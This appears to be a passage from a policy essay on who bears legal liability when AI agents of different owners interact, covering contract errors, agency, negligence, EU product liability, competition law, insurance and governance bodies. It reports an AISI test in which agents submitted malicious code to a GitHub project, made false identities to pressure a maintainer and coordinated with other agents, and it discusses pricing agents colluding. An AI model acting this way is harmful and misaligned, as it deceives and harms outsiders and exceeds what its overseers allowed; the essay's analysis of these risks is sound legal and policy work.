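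It can also be hard to decide whether a deal that software made by mistake is binding. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the company that had profited, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority asked what its programmer had known when he wrote it. That test works less well for a language model, which may negotiate in ways nobody anticipated. Under the UN model law, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. If a seller's agent offered 2,000 bearings for one dollar, the buyer could not enforce the offer, but an unusually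 good discount would be harder to judge.

### Agency law as an analogy

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes the authority a principal gave from the authority the principal appeared to give. In the server purchase, the manager had cut the limit to $10,000 before the agent agreed to pay $16,000. With a human employee, the seller could enforce the deal if the buyer's own conduct had led the seller to reasonably believe that the employee had authority. The buyer could then seek compensation from the employee.

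An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so the second step is impossible. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan). The company can still dispute causation, so if three companies' agents interacted, each company could blame another's agent.

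Srinivasan also argues that employers' liability for their workers breaks down when agents delegate across companies, because nobody authorised the specific action. This is too strong, since employers can be liable for unauthorised acts that employees commit in the course of the job. But the doctrine does require an employer, and if the supplier's sales agent picks a stranger's translation agent during a negotiation, it is unclear whether the translation agent works for the supplier, its own operator or both.

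### Negligence and people outside the network

A person who has no contract with the defendant may be able to sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that breaching it caused their damage. The manufacturer would struggle to sue the freight firm this way, because many common-law courts reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties without a special relationship.

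In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) affected people who did not know they were dealing with agents. AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

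In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

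The maintainer had no contract with AISI or Anthropic, and a negligence claim would fail without damage. If the maintainer had approved the code and it had destroyed a user's files, the user could cite AISI's own account that it had no live monitoring designed for the test, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had not revisited its view of the risk quickly enough as models improved. AISI could reply that its settings were common practice and that it did not anticipate such severe behaviour. It could blame Anthropic's model, Anthropic could blame the missing filters, and both could blame the maintainer for approving the code. A court can divide responsibility between several careless parties, but the user would first have to prove that at least one of them was careless.

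Now that a company has publicly reported this behaviour, the next organisation to run such a test will find it harder to call the behaviour unforeseeable. The report would also have helped a claimant suing the company that published it, which gives other companies a reason to keep quiet. Legislators could reduce this problem by barring courts from using voluntary incident reports as evidence of fault, while leaving the underlying logs available to claimants.

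### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability law does not require claimants to prove carelessness. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

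The pump manufacturer can't use the directive to recover its $90,000. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. But suppose a household's personal agent and a heating company's agent together switch off the heating during a frost, and the pipes burst. Several of its provisions would help the householder.

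- **Connected products:** A court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with this one.
- **Evidence:** Once the claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
- **Complexity:** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the householder need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.
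- **Several companies:** If two companies are liable for the same damage, the householder can recover the full amount from either. A third party's contribution does not reduce a company's liability.

The householder still needs at least one defective product. If both agents were as safe as anyone could expect and only an unforeseeable combination of them caused the damage, the claim could fail. The extent of a manufacturer's responsibility for what its agent connects to is also unclear. The directive covers faulty components that a manufacturer integrates or allows others to connect, but an agent that chooses its own tools might connect to one its manufacturer has never heard of. A court would then have to decide whether a general permission to use outside tools counts as consent.

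#### Application date and national adoption

The EU Product Liability Directive covers products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Countries had until 9 December to adopt national laws. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before that deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

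Delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Until Austria adopts a law, an injured Austrian has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The laws that countries adopt may also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland's and Sweden's proposals seem to make it easier for claimants to benefit from the rule on complexity, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

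### Competition law and the missing agreement

Negligence and product liability law offer little help when sellers' agents keep prices high, because the agents may work perfectly. Competition law is the natural remedy, but its main rules on collusion require some form of coordination between companies. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", and US law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two sellers whose agents only watch and respond to each other's public prices have probably broken neither rule. Legislators could prohibit the outcome instead, but it would be hard to distinguish these sellers from honest ones, who also have to respond to their rivals' prices.

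Competitors can collude through a shared platform. In the Lithuanian case *Eturas*, the operator of an online booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts at 3%. The EU's top court ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies aware of the message had joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. If a bearings marketplace sent such a message today, perhaps only the suppliers' AI agents would read it, and the ruling does not settle whether the suppliers themselves would then count as aware of it.

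### Binding rules and official guidance

Legislators and agencies have begun to address AI agents directly, but most of what they have written is advice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for companies that deploy agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cybersecurity agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The EU's AI Act is binding, but its accompanying code of practice is voluntary.

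| Text | Legal force | What it contributes | Gap for agents of different owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Binding | Duties for providers and deployers of AI systems and for developers of general-purpose models | No rule for dividing a loss between interacting agents' owners |
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI** | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Tells developers of the most advanced models to consider collusion and conflict between AI systems | Does not cover the companies that deploy agents or run marketplaces |
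| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Binding through national laws | Compensation for people harmed by defective software | Excludes companies' own losses |
| **Singapore's framework** | Guidance | Keeps deployers accountable and recognises risks between organisations | Leaves the division of duties with outside companies to contracts |
| **Five Eyes guidance** | Guidance | Security measures, including for other companies' tools and agents | Does not say who pays when agents of two organisations cause a loss |
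| **NIST's agent work** | Research and voluntary standards | Agent identity and authorisation | Sets no rules on liability |

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Ordinary purchasing is not classed as high-risk, so these duties would mostly not apply to the agents in the bearings deal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU also delayed a core part of the Act in 2026.

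The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whatever their customers use the models for. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and can impose fines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says the office has since asked companies how they comply. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised its enforcement, including against companies that do too little to keep control of their models.

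*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) welcomed the code of practice as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents. The code is a useful start, but a developer can test a model for collusion before release without seeing how two customers' sales agents behave in the same market.

IMDA goes further in recognising the problem, warning in its framework that different organisations' pricing agents could converge on high prices and that testing becomes harder when a company can't see inside another's system. It advises companies to clarify each side's obligations in contracts with outside parties, ask for disclosures, and reconsider a deployment if gaps remain. This works when the outside party is a vendor that wants the company's business, but it does little about a stranger's agent and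 nothing for someone like the GitHub maintainer, who never chose to deal with an agent.

The Five Eyes guidance includes a scenario close to the bearings purchase. An organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments, while the logs look legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend defining legal accountability in the organisation's policies and using agents only for low-risk tasks. The guidance states that it is not legal advice, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, which would make a negligence claim harder to defend for a manufacturer that ignored it.

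The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its relevance to liability is mainly indirect. As Srinivasan notes, even perfect logs can't lead to a responsible company unless each agent has an identity that others can verify.

### Who should govern the network

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop on these gaps in Paris in 2026. The resulting memo, summarised in the foundation's *New Memo*, sets out five areas for action.

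- **Identify:** develop standard agent IDs and model registries.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including for conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** watch continuously and contain problems automatically.
- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

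It is easier to agree on the list of actions than on who should carry out each one. The Cooperative AI Foundation made the second question a topic for a later seminar (*When AI Agents Meet*). There are at least five candidates for the central role.

#### Existing law and contracts

Companies know their own business better than legislators do, and they can agree on rules in advance. A marketplace could define "deadline", make late sellers pay 1% of the price per day and send disputes to an arbitrator. Courts can adapt old doctrines to new cases, as they did with trading programs. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, argues that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force (Stanciuc).

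However, contracts protect only the parties that sign them, and a small supplier may have to accept whatever a large customer demands. Socialist and Green members want the Commission to bring back liability rules it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. The AISI incident supports her case, because the Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer that never put its product on the market or into service.

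New rules could also set how several companies share a loss. Srinivasan offers legislators three options. Suppose a court holds the supplier 50% responsible for the $90,000, the freight firm 30% and the seller of the sales agent 20%, but the supplier is bankrupt.

| Rule | What the manufacturer can recover |
|---|---|
| **Joint and several liability** | $90,000 from either solvent company, which can then seek a contribution from the other |
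| **Proportional fault** | $27,000 from the freight firm and $18,000 from the seller of the sales agent |
| **Presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent** | $90,000 from that developer, unless it disproves its responsibility |

Joint liability protects victims best, but it could make a company with a small share of the fault pay all the damages. The presumption gives the victim an obvious defendant in a star-shaped network with one orchestrator. In the bearings purchase, however, each firm's agent coordinated only part of the work, so the firms would probably argue over which one was the coordinator.

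#### Duties on deployers

The company that deploys an agent decides what it may do and profits from its work. If the agent carries a verifiable identity, outsiders can also identify the deployer more easily than they can identify the model developer or a tool provider. Deployers also have practical ways to reduce risk. For example, the pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, by default confines agents from outside vendors to those vendors' own software. This prevents many untested interactions, but also some useful ones.

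A deployer can't repair a flaw in a rented model or see market-wide harm. For example, two suppliers could each meet every duty of care while their agents keep prices high. Heavy duties could also discourage small companies, which have fewer staff to test and monitor agents. In my reading of these cases, deployers should answer first for their own agents' actions only if they can recover part of the cost from vendors that caused the problem.

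#### Duties on platforms and protocol operators

A marketplace operator can see both sides of a trade, set common definitions and slow everyone's orders at once. If it can prevent a loss for less than its members could, there is a good economic argument for making it responsible. The Product Liability Directive already takes a limited step in this direction. Under certain conditions, a platform where consumers buy from traders can become liable if it fails to identify a responsible company within a month of a request.

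The argument is much weaker for protocol maintainers. They publish message formats but don't see the messages, and they can't stop companies from using the formats badly. If they faced claims for every failed A2A order, many volunteers and companies would stop contributing. A duty to fix known security flaws promptly and warn users would be more reasonable. Duties on marketplaces also give traders a reason to move to the open internet, where there is no operator to hold responsible.

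#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would pay victims even if the responsible company were bankrupt, as motor insurance does. Insurers could also charge less to companies that limit their agents' permissions and keep good logs, which would reward safety without a detailed law. But insurers would need data on past losses, and little exists for interacting agents.

Losses that happen together are a more serious obstacle. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $1 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $1 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $100 million. Insurers therefore have reason to be cautious, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers,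 introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A government could cover the largest losses, but taxpayers would then bear a risk that the companies created.

The Product Liability Directive also lets countries set up special schemes, preferably not funded with public money, to compensate victims when no liable company can pay. A levy on companies that deploy agents could fund a similar scheme for losses with no identifiable fault. This would help victims but would give no particular company a reason to be more careful.

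#### A public body with system-wide data

Only somebody who can observe many companies' agents can detect collusion or a buying rush that spans several marketplaces. A public body could require companies to report and could investigate without a commercial interest in the result. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare this to shipping, where tracking systems broadcast a vessel's position, speed and identity, and international law requires cooperation. They propose registries, unique IDs and central incident reporting for AI. The comparison has limits, because AI agents are much easier than ships to copy quickly in large numbers or to run in secret.

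Experience in finance suggests that such a body would be slow and expensive to set up. After the flash crash of 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission decided it needed a single record of share orders across all markets. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build one, but brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020, and by 2024 the record cost more than $200 million a year. Share trading already had licensed brokers, common identifiers and a regulator with clear powers, none of which exist for purchasing agents on the open internet.

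A regulator could start by collecting just incident reports and hourly totals from large marketplaces, and request detailed records only when the totals look suspicious. This would limit the cost and the amount of confidential data held in one place. However, the regulator would miss trade outside those marketplaces, and it could not monitor agents in other countries unless regulators there agreed to share data.
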